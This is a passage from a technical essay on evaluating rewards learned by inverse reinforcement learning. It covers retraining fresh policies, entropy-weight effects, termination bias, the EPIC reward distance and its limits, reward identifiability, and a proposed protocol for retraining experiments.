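Vaidheeswaran and colleagues also derived routes from the rewards without training a PPO policy. For the linear reward they used soft value iteration, the exact solver from maximum-entropy IRL. The resulting routes followed the right corridor and strayed at most 45.6 kilometres from the real ones on average, but they were too short and did not end at the destination. Routes from the AIRL and PEMIRL rewards were 12 to 14 times the correct length. When the researchers used soft value iteration for these rewards too, the routes strayed by 947 and 1,030 kilometres.

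Because AIRL and PEMIRL failed almost identically, Vaidheeswaran and colleagues blame the nonlinear form of the reward rather than the ship descriptions. This narrows down the source of the problem but does not explain why PPO could reach the destination using the same rewards.

The entropy bonus is one likely cause. Soft value iteration gives it a weight of 1, while the PPO runs used 0.01. A ship that chooses among all available moves at random earns a bonus equal to the logarithm of their number, about 1.9 per step on this map. At a weight of 1, wandering for 100 extra steps earns about 190, so the ship will wander unless the reward penalizes those steps by more than that. At PPO's weight, the same detour earns about 1.9.

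The linear reward was fitted inside this calculation, so training could adjust it to offset the bonus. The discriminators' rewards were fitted against PPO policies, and nothing in that training made them large enough to offset a bonus a hundred times bigger. The retraining guarantee for maximum-entropy IRL also holds only if the entropy weight stays the same.

Errors in the reward may also contribute. Soft value iteration considers every cell on the map, including waters that no ship in the data ever crossed, so it finds any place where the reward is much too high. A PPO policy with 12,800 practice voyages explores less and may never find it. Repeating the calculation with an entropy weight of 0.01 would help separate the two explanations. If the routes became realistic, the entropy bonus was the cause. If ships still circled in remote waters, the reward was probably wrong there.

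## How to read a pass or a failure

A fresh policy's ground-truth score depends on the frozen reward, the RL algorithm and the rules of the environment, so a good reward can fail the retraining test and a bad one can pass it. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) raised both problems and proposed comparing reward functions directly instead. Evaluators can keep the test and catch many of these errors with a few extra measurements.

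### Scoring the fresh policy and the expert on the learned reward

After a failure, the easiest check is to score both the fresh policy and the expert on the learned reward, as we did earlier for the corner and the maze. Suppose the expert scores 100 on the ground-truth reward and 60 on the learned one, while the fresh policy scores 40 on the ground-truth reward.

| Fresh policy's score on the learned reward | Expert's score on it | Likely cause of the failure |
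|---|---|---|
| 75 | 60 | The reward ranks the wrong behaviour above the expert's |
| 35 | 60 | RL has not yet optimised the reward |
| 60 | 60 | The reward doesn't distinguish the two behaviours |

As in the maze, a score of 35 doesn't rule out some other behaviour that earns 90. One way to look for such behaviour is to train a policy to copy the expert and then continue training it on the frozen reward. If the policy stays near 60 and keeps its ground-truth score, the expert's behaviour is at least a local optimum. If the policy climbs to 90 while its ground-truth score falls, the reward was wrong as well as hard to optimise.

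Both scores should come from the same starting states. Shaping subtracts the starting state's potential, Φ(s₀), from the return, so if the potential is 30 at one start and 0 at another, the same behaviour scores 30 points higher from the second. Gleave and colleagues show that when starts vary, shaping can make the returns of two unrelated rewards look almost perfectly correlated.

The comparison should also include any entropy bonus. Suppose a fresh policy collects a reward of 55 over 100 steps, with an average entropy of 1 and an entropy weight of 0.1. Its bonus is 10, for a total of 65. An expert with a reward of 60 and an average entropy of 0.1 over the same number of steps totals 61. The policy beats the expert on the objective it trained on, although comparing reward alone would suggest that RL fell short.

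### Failures that are not the reward's fault

A soft-optimal policy depends on the reward divided by the entropy weight. If action A is worth 1 more than action B and the weight is 1, the policy picks A with probability 0.73. Dividing the reward by ten lowers this to 0.52, and dividing the entropy weight by ten as well restores 0.73. Some RL software rescales rewards or tunes the entropy weight automatically, so an experimenter can change this ratio without noticing. Retraining at several weights will reveal the problem, though picking the best weight by its ground-truth score uses information that someone with only demonstrations lacks.

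A correct reward can fail if the policy trains too briefly or rarely finds any reward, as EvIL's results on walking robots suggested. The *GRACE* experiments by Sapora and colleagues show why a control run on the true reward matters. They used BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds with instructions such as opening a door, and the true reward was sparse, with no credit for partial progress. The table compares success rates for PPO policies trained on the true reward and on the reward programs that *GRACE* recovered from demonstrations.

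| Task | True reward | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|
| OpenDoorLoc | 39% | 100% |
| GoToDoor | 74% | 99% |
| PlaceBetween | 9% | 9% |
| OpenMatchingDoor | 79% | 35% |
| SortColors | 0% | 0% |

In PlaceBetween, the agent must put one object between two others. The 9 per cent success rate with the recovered reward is weak evidence against it, because the true reward did no better. The 35 per cent in OpenMatchingDoor is stronger evidence, because PPO reached 79 per cent on the true reward. In OpenDoorLoc and GoToDoor, the recovered rewards were easier to learn from than the true ones.

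PPO could not learn SortColors with either reward, so retraining can't show whether the recovered reward is any good. Sapora and colleagues read the reward programs and found that some gave credit for picking up and dropping both balls without checking where they landed.

### Episodes that end early

In many simulated tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls, so a constant positive reward teaches the policy to stay upright. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this with an untrained GAIL discriminator. It output 0.5 for every state and action, so the reward, −log(1 − D), was always 0.69. On Hopper, this constant reward produced returns of around 1,000, about a third of the expert's and better than behavioural cloning, even though it contained no information from the expert.

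A fresh policy that reaches a third of the expert's score on Hopper may therefore have learned nothing from the reward except to avoid falling. Walker episodes also normally end with a fall, so a policy trained on a constant reward could partly pass there too, but its score needs to be measured separately. HalfCheetah episodes normally have a fixed length, which removes this bias.

When the expert finishes a task quickly, a positive reward has the opposite effect on the test. In an example from Kostrikov and colleagues, an agent moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, where the episode ends. It can also go back from state 2 to state 1. Suppose the discriminator is optimal against a policy that goes back once before finishing. Its outputs are 1/2 for the move to state 2, 2/3 for the move to the goal and 0 for going back, which give rewards of 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With γ = 0.99, the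 expert's direct route earns 1.78, going back once earns 2.44, and going back and forth forever earns about 35, so a fresh policy trained to the optimum never reaches the goal.

AIRL's learned reward can be positive or negative, and its theorem guarantees recovery of the true reward only up to a constant. The constant doesn't matter when episodes have a fixed length, but it can matter when a robot ends the episode by falling over. If the true reward averages 0.5 per step and the learned reward is 0.6 lower, the robot loses an average of 0.1 per step and gets a higher total learned reward by falling over immediately.

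Kostrikov and colleagues remove the bias by treating the time after an episode ends as a separate state with its own learned reward. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 0.69 at every step is worth 69 in total. If the end state also gives 0.69 per step, falling and standing are worth the same. In tests on a simulated robot arm with 600 human demonstrations, adversarial imitation with the positive reward failed completely without an end-state reward but learned quickly with one. Anyone who retrains on such a reward has to freeze its end-state value too.

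### Good policies from the wrong rule

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, found a reward that passed for a different reason. They trained networks to predict the true reward directly, using transitions from an expert policy. This is easier than IRL because the training data include the true rewards.

In one grid world, the agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal block in one of two corners. Michaud and colleagues measured which pixels affected the reward network's output, then tested the network on handmade transitions. It had learned to give 1 when no goal block was visible after the move and 0 when one was. This matches the true reward in the training environment because the agent covers the block when it arrives. But when they deleted the block, the network gave about 1 even though the agent had not reached a goal.

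PPO policies trained on this reward did almost as well as policies trained on the true one. They also did well in a changed environment with a block in each corner. There the learned reward was about 0 for reaching a block and slightly negative otherwise, so reaching a block was still the best choice. The reward passed in both environments despite using the wrong rule. Michaud and colleagues point out that it would fail if some object removed all the goal blocks, because the policy would go to that object and earn nothing on the true reward.

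The results for the Atari game Seaquest were less clear. The network relied mainly on the score display, and its predictions became noisy without it. A policy trained on the noisy reward scored 540, which is 58 per cent of the 934 scored by a policy trained on the true reward in the same version of the game. This is only a partial pass. With the display present, a policy trained on the learned reward reached 41 per cent of the score of one trained on the true reward.

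In Breakout, the network tracked the ball, a more sensible cue, and its predictions stayed accurate without the display. Yet its policies reached only 39 per cent of the true reward's score with the display and 35 per cent without it. So the percentages don't rank the networks by the quality of the rules they learned. Michaud and colleagues give one figure per setting, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

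### Comparing reward functions directly

Retraining in one environment shows only which behaviour the reward ranks highest there. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. A policy trained from scratch goes to A and passes. If A later becomes unreachable, the policy goes to C, the user's last choice.

Gleave and colleagues' alternative, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), measures the distance between two reward functions without training a policy:

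1. Remove shaping from each reward R by replacing it with R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]. The capitals S, A and S′ stand for states and actions drawn at random from fixed distributions.
2. Draw transitions from a chosen coverage distribution and calculate the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards.
3. Convert the correlation to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). This is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

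To check the first step, take a reward that consists entirely of shaping. Suppose γ = 0.9 and there are two equally likely states, with potentials 0 and 10. Moving from the first state to the second earns 9. The three correction terms are −4.95, −4.5 and +0.45, so the adjusted reward is 0.

Adding a constant or scaling by a positive number doesn't change a correlation, so EPIC also assigns a distance of zero to rewards that differ only in these ways. Such rewards have the same optimal policies when episodes never end. But scaling can change a policy trained with an entropy bonus, and adding a constant can change one trained on episodes that end early. An EPIC distance of zero therefore doesn't guarantee a pass in practice.

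Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret from optimising one reward instead of the other is at most

16 K ‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ measures the size of the reward used for scoring. K is an upper limit on the two optimal policies' coverage ratios, measured against the coverage distribution. The bound can cover changed dynamics, which a retraining run in one environment can't. But it is often loose. With 100 states, four actions and uniform coverage, K can be as large as 40,000.

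"Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" tests EPIC in the maze from the AIRL paper. The table gives distances from the true reward under three coverage distributions, and returns averaged over nine training seeds. Returns closer to zero are better. "Regression" means predicting the true reward directly, and Mirage is a reward designed to fool EPIC.

| Reward | Distance: random moves | Distance: expert | Distance: mixture | Co-trained policy | Fresh policy, source | Fresh policy, moved wall |
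|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | – | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | – | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state-action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | – | −30.4 | −29.1 |

AIRL's co-trained policies matched a policy trained on the true reward, but policies trained from scratch on the learned reward failed. They failed even with the wall in its original place, so moving the wall can't explain the failure. Fu and colleagues had reported that the state-only reward transferred in this maze. The two studies might disagree because their implementations differ, and another AIRL run might have produced a better reward. The large EPIC distances suggest that the rewards were wrong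 and not just slow to learn from.

Mirage equals the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Random moves rarely reach that spot and the expert almost never does, so under either distribution Mirage looks closer to the true reward than any of the learned rewards do. Of the three distributions, only the mixture reveals the error, because the expert gets around the wall and random moves then lead away from the goal. The fresh policies found the spot on their own. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that any such test, including retraining, gives information only about the transitions it visits.

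To remove shaping, EPIC evaluates a learned reward on randomly paired states, including pairs that no single move could connect. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that this means evaluating the reward outside its training distribution, where its values are inaccurate. *STARC* (2023) proves that no metric of EPIC's type is sound, meaning that a small distance doesn't guarantee a small regret relative to the range of returns that policies can achieve.

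Suppose, for example, that a fair coin toss determines the next state, whatever the agent does, and that two rewards both give +100 for heads and −100 for tails. The first also adds 0.5 for action A and subtracts 0.5 for action B, while the second does the reverse. Their correlation is 0.99995 and their EPIC distance is 0.005, less than any learned reward's distance in the maze, but the best policy for one is the worst for the other. The regret bound still holds because the ±100 terms make ‖R‖ large.

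EPIC also needs a true reward to compare with. When there is none, Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping rewards learned by different methods or from different data, and trusting large groups more. This can help, but methods that use the same dataset may all be affected by its gaps.

### Fresh policies compared with co-trained ones

Published comparisons sometimes apply different tests to different methods. In *GRACE*'s BabyAI experiments, the search for a reward program used a fixed set of trajectories and trained no policy alongside it, so the PPO scores are retraining results. GAIL's scores probably come from co-trained policies, since *GRACE* doesn't mention retraining on GAIL's reward. On the walking robots, *GRACE* trained policies in up to ten rounds, and its algorithm doesn't specify whether the policy restarts between rounds, so its scores there are harder to classify.

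Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, also learn the reward without training a policy on it. They fit a diffusion model to the expert's actions and use it to estimate how Q, the expert's long-term value, varies between actions. After adjusting these values to be consistent from one state to the next, they compute the reward as Q(s, a) − γV(s′).

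The loop-free reward is evaluated by training a new SAC policy on the finished reward. Charts for the maze and kitchen tasks show this policy's final score as a fixed value beside the other methods' learning curves. Those curves are plotted against IRL training steps, which suggests that they show co-trained policies. If so, the loop-free reward passed a harder test, but the results don't show how well the other methods' rewards would have done on it.

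The running times may not be comparable either. In the smallest maze, the loop-free method took 0.43 hours and AIRL took 1.38 hours. AIRL's time includes training a policy, but the breakdown for the loop-free method lists no time for the SAC run. Someone who needs a policy as well as a reward may therefore save less than the difference between these times.

Chen and colleagues compare learned rewards more fairly by calculating each one's correlation with the true reward on the same samples. Averaged over six tasks, the correlation was 0.77 for their method, 0.69 for the next best and 0.66 for AIRL. Unlike EPIC, this correlation doesn't remove shaping.

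The correlation was also a poor guide to retraining success across the three mazes. From the smallest maze to the largest, the loop-free reward's correlations were 0.83, 0.76 and 0.84, while SAC policies trained on it succeeded 98, 39 and 31 per cent of the time. The largest maze had the highest correlation and the lowest success rate. Difficulty exploring the larger mazes is a plausible reason, and training SAC on the true reward in each maze would help test this.

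On Hopper, the same method's policies scored 3,414 with its default settings, or 83 per cent of the expert's 4,098. In Kostrikov and colleagues' experiments, a constant reward achieved only a third of the expert's score. The comparison is rough because the experts and simulator versions differ, but survival alone is unlikely to explain the method's score.

### A protocol for retraining

These steps would prevent most of the misreadings above:

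1. **Repeat both stages.** Learn at least five rewards from different random seeds and train at least five policies on each. Suppose 15 of the 25 policies succeed. If they are all the policies for three of the rewards, reward learning is unreliable. If three succeed on every reward, policy training is the likelier problem.
2. **Keep the settings consistent.** Use the same entropy weight, reward scale and treatment of finished episodes as during reward learning, and publish them.
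3. **Run two controls.** With the same code and budget, train policies on the true reward and on a constant reward. If these score 3,000 and 1,000, a fresh policy that scores 1,600 has closed 30 per cent of the gap, although its score is 53 per cent of the true reward's.
4. **Score the fresh policy and the expert on the learned reward.** Use the same starting states and include any entropy bonus.
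5. **Train some policies for several times the normal length.** Publish the whole learning curve, since a reward can pass at first and fail later, as PBRR's insulin reward did.
6. **Report both tests for every method.** Give the scores of the co-trained and fresh policies side by side, including those for rival methods.

Without a ground-truth reward, the true-reward control is impossible, but the constant-reward control and the fourth step still work. The full set takes 25 retraining runs per method, plus five for each control. All the methods can share the control runs. Someone who can do only ten retraining runs should train two policies on each of five rewards, because ten policies trained on a single reward would not show how much the method's rewards vary.

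## Whether a reward that cannot retrain a policy was learned at all

Suppose the controls show that RL optimised a frozen reward and the fresh policy still behaves badly, although the co-trained policy matched the expert. The reward is then at fault, and one could say either that the method learned a bad reward or that it learned a policy and no reward at all. Which description fits depends on what the method was meant to produce and on which differences between two rewards matter.

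### Policy learning with a reward inside it

McKinney and colleagues take the strictest position. They accept that someone who needs a policy only for the exact training environment can keep the co-trained policy and discard the reward. But they argue that a method whose reward works only for that policy doesn't learn a reward function. At most, it learns a policy from preferences, and the reward network supplies "a helpful inductive bias" during training.

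Ni and colleagues make a similar distinction in IRL. Their f-IRL paper lists ten methods and marks whether each recovers a stationary reward, with a cross for GAIL and a tick for AIRL. The marks are based on how the methods work, not on how their rewards performed. Ni and colleagues never retrained a policy on GAIL's discriminator, and they gave AIRL a tick even though the one AIRL reward they tested trained a policy with a negative return. In the Arctic shipping study, fresh policies trained on GAIL's rewards completed most of their voyages, so a method marked with a cross can still produce a reward that trains a new policy.

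Ni and colleagues' closest evidence about GAIL comes from a different task, in which a point starts in one corner of a square room and the expert visits every part of the room equally often. The rewards from f-IRL and maximum-entropy IRL rose with distance from the start, which makes sense because distant places are harder to reach. GAIL's discriminator had a different pattern, which they say does not lead to even coverage.

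The strict position needs a qualification, because even a correct reward can fail to train a policy. For example, PPO never learned the SortColors task from the true reward. A learned reward should therefore be judged by the best policy for it, and a retraining run is evidence about that policy.

Some results also don't fit an all-or-nothing verdict. On the disabled ant, AIRL's state-only reward fell well short of the true reward but still produced a new gait, so it must have captured part of the task. Policies retrained on PEMIRL's reward did far better than the policy trained alongside it. Learning a policy and learning a reward are separate achievements, as McKinney and colleagues maintain, and a method can do either without the other.

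### Methods that promise only a policy

"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" presents GAIL as a way to extract a policy directly from demonstrations. GAIL can achieve that aim even if its discriminator can't train a new policy, and calling GAIL a policy-learning method is consistent with that aim.

"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" treats imitation as an optimisation problem with one constraint per state-action pair: the policy must visit the pair as often as the expert does. The dual problem is to find a Lagrange multiplier for each constraint. The reward from a completed IRL run is this set of multipliers, and the policy is the solution to the original problem. Older methods adjust the multipliers and solve for the policy each time. GAIL searches for the policy directly, and it can find the right policy without ending on the right multipliers.

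Ho and Ermon suggest viewing IRL as a procedure for producing a policy that matches the expert's state-action visits. This view suits imitation but leaves out the other uses of a reward.

A reward that made the policy match the demonstrations exactly would not always be useful. In a large environment, a limited set of demonstrations omits most state-action pairs, and Ho and Ermon point out that exact matching would forbid the policy from visiting them. With an entropy bonus, only an infinitely negative reward can reduce an action's probability to zero, so the exact solution would penalize everything the expert happened not to do in the demonstrations. Practical methods relax the matching, and the form of the relaxation helps determine the reward.

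This defence doesn't extend to AIRL. Fu and colleagues proposed AIRL as a way to learn rewards robust to changes in dynamics, so an AIRL reward that can't train a new policy from scratch doesn't meet the method's goal.

### Which rewards count as the same

Requiring a method to recover the exact true reward would be too strict, because demonstrations can't single it out. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much they leave open when the expert maximises reward plus an entropy bonus with weight λ. Take the expert's policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Exactly one reward makes π optimal with v as its value function:

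f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. With 16 states and four actions, a reward consists of 64 numbers. The policy fixes only 48 of them, because its probabilities must add up to 1 in each state. The other 16 are the values of v, and the expert's behaviour reveals nothing about them.

If v is zero everywhere, the reward is λ log π, which describes an agent that likes certain actions for their own sake and finds no state better than any other. Other choices of v describe agents that take the same actions because of where they lead. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend this kind of result to continuous states and actions, where the expert's behaviour determines the reward up to shaping and up to changes in states the expert never visits.

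Some of these differences are harmless. According to Cao and colleagues, Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) lists the changes to a reward that leave various kinds of data and uses of the reward unaffected. Data are sufficient for a use if every reward that fits them gives the same result in that use. The table applies this approach to tasks that cannot end early, with the entropy weight held fixed.

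| Change to the reward | Same optimal policies in the source | Same soft-optimal policy in the source | Same optimal policies under new dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping that uses the next state actually reached | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Multiplying by a positive constant | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shaping averaged over the source's next states and stored for each action | Yes | Yes | Not guaranteed |
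| Moving reward between an action's possible next states without changing the average | Yes | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Making inferior actions better or worse while keeping them inferior | Yes | No | Not guaranteed |

Every change in the table is harmless when a fresh policy is trained to the optimum in the source environment without an entropy bonus. Successful retraining there therefore requires much less than recovering the true reward. The learned reward doesn't even have to preserve all the optimal policies, because the fresh policy needs to find only one.

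A learned reward is harder to reuse when the dynamics change. Suppose an action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability, and the true reward is 0 either way. A learned reward of +10 for X and −10 for Y also averages 0, so it fits the source environment perfectly. If the action leads to X nine times out of ten in the target environment, its average learned reward is 8, and a policy trained from scratch there may keep repeating it. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the dynamics change, shifting reward between possible next states in this way can give the learned reward any average in the target environment. The proof requires a reward that depends on the next state. A reward that depends only on the current state and action avoids this problem, but it can still contain shaping tied to the source dynamics.

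Demonstrations from a second environment can remove the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues prove that if two experts share a reward but face sufficiently different dynamics or discount factors, their policies determine the reward up to a constant. In the two-button example, a reward that penalises the right button fits the expert's behaviour until someone swaps the wiring. The expert then presses right, which rules that reward out. In practice, the equations that combine the two environments can be almost redundant, and then small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the reward.

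Ambiguity does not account for the rewards that failed because they ranked the wrong behaviour highest. According to Skalse and colleagues, a reward that fits an optimal expert can take almost any value in states the expert never visits, as long as the steps leading there cancel any resulting gain. A reward of 10 per step in the corner of the room would fit only if entering the corner carried a penalty of up to about 900 points in a 100-step episode. The learned reward in that example had no such penalty, so it was incompatible with the expert's behaviour. This strengthens the case that the method had not learned the expert's reward, even up to harmless differences.

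Preference comparisons leave even less ambiguity about the reward. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited comparisons between pieces of behaviour of every length determine the reward for every possible transition, provided the labeller follows the Bradley-Terry model. McKinney and colleagues used clips of equal length in HalfCheetah, which can't reveal a constant added to every step's reward, but such a constant makes no difference when episodes have a fixed length. The failures they found are therefore more likely to come from limited data or the network's fit to it than from a limit on what comparisons can reveal.

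### What imitation needs from a reward

A reward can be useful for imitation even if it fails the standard of source retraining. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, start from earlier studies' finding that initialising the policy with behavioural cloning gives adversarial imitation little of the expected speed-up, because the policy gets worse as soon as adversarial training starts.

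Xu and colleagues trace this to the reward, which still starts at random. Write r* for the true reward, and r₁ and π₁ for the initial reward and policy. Their bound on the average shortfall over K rounds includes the term

(1/K) × [ ( J(π_E, r*) − J(π₁, r*) ) − ( J(π_E, r₁) − J(π₁, r₁) ) ].

This term is zero if the initial reward puts the same gap between the expert and the initial policy as the true reward does. Shaping cancels out of this gap, as it does in the imitation game, so a reward close to any shaped version of the true one makes the term small.

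If the expert is soft-optimal with an entropy weight of 1, the log of the expert's policy is one of these shaped versions. Xu and colleagues therefore clone the expert and use the clone as the initial policy and its log as the initial reward. Ordinary adversarial training then updates both. On eight simulated control tasks, with three seeds each, their method learned at least as fast as earlier ones. Starting with only the cloned policy was about as slow as starting from scratch and was sometimes unstable.

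The guarantee covers a policy drawn at random from all K rounds, during which the reward keeps changing. The learning curves also track the policy trained alongside the reward. Neither applies to a new policy trained from scratch on the final reward.

A fresh policy trained to completion on the initial reward, with an entropy weight of 1, would reproduce the cloned policy, including the small mistakes that accumulate over a long episode. Xu and colleagues argue that these mistakes do little harm to the reward, because the reward scores one action at a time and is accurate near the expert's states. That is reasonable if later rounds will correct the reward, but a frozen reward is never corrected.

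If the cloned policy is good, this reward passes the retraining test in the source environment, even though it contains no information beyond what is in the cloned policy. So passing in that environment is not enough to show that a method learned what the expert was trying to achieve.

### Information in the whole sequence of rewards

A defender of adversarial methods could reply that retraining on the final reward discards most of what the method learned. In GAIL, the demonstrations influence the policy only through the discriminator, so if the policy matches the expert, the information about the expert must have come through the sequence of rewards that trained it. Ni and colleagues describe this reward as non-stationary, which suggests that the final reward holds only part of that information.

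But each of those rewards was also a response to the policy's errors at the time. In the one-state example, the expert picks A with probability 0.8, so its log-odds are log 4, or 1.39. Suppose the policy starts at log-odds of 0 and each round moves it by half the current reward gap between A and B. With the log-ratio reward, that gap is 1.39 minus the policy's log-odds. The moves are 0.69, 0.35, 0.17 and so on, and they add up to 1.39.

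A recording of these rewards is of little use for training a policy that starts somewhere other than 0. If the rewards are replayed to a new policy that also starts at 0, it ends at the expert's probability of 0.8. A policy that starts at −2, where it picks A with probability 0.12, ends at −0.61 and picks A with probability 0.35. One that starts at 1 overshoots and ends up picking A with probability 0.92. A live discriminator would have brought all three to 0.8, and so would AIRL's fixed reward with an entropy weight of 1.

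Neural networks may be more forgiving, since randomly initialised policies often behave alike at first even though their weights differ. The retraining experiments by McKinney, Glazer, Sapora, Mu and their colleagues don't settle this, because they froze the final reward. A direct test would go like this:

1. Save the reward after every update, along with the amount of policy training it received. In Sapora and colleagues' robot experiments, this would mean about 2,441 saved rewards.
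2. Replay the sequence to a policy with the original starting weights and random seed, to check that the recording reproduces the co-trained policy.
3. Replay it on the same schedule to policies with new starting weights and seeds.
4. For comparison, train other new policies on the sequence in shuffled order, on the average output of the saved rewards and on the final reward alone, all for the same number of steps.

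Each replay takes about as much compute as an ordinary retraining run. If new policies match the expert when trained on the replayed sequence but fail when trained on the final reward, the sequence contains reusable information, and "helpful inductive bias" understates its value. If only the original policy succeeds, the rewards were corrections for that policy. If training on the average reward also works, the run contained a usable stationary reward, and the experimenter should have kept the average instead of the last reward.

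Even if replaying the sequence worked, the sequence would not be a reward function in the usual sense. It gives the same action different rewards at different points in training, so it doesn't define a best policy. A user with a faster RL algorithm would also have to guess when to move on to the next reward. NEAR's switching rule solves this problem for its series of noise levels, but those rewards don't depend on the mistakes of an earlier policy, as the rewards in an adversarial sequence do. Replaying an adversarial sequence to train a robot with different legs would be a much harder test, because that robot would make different mistakes.
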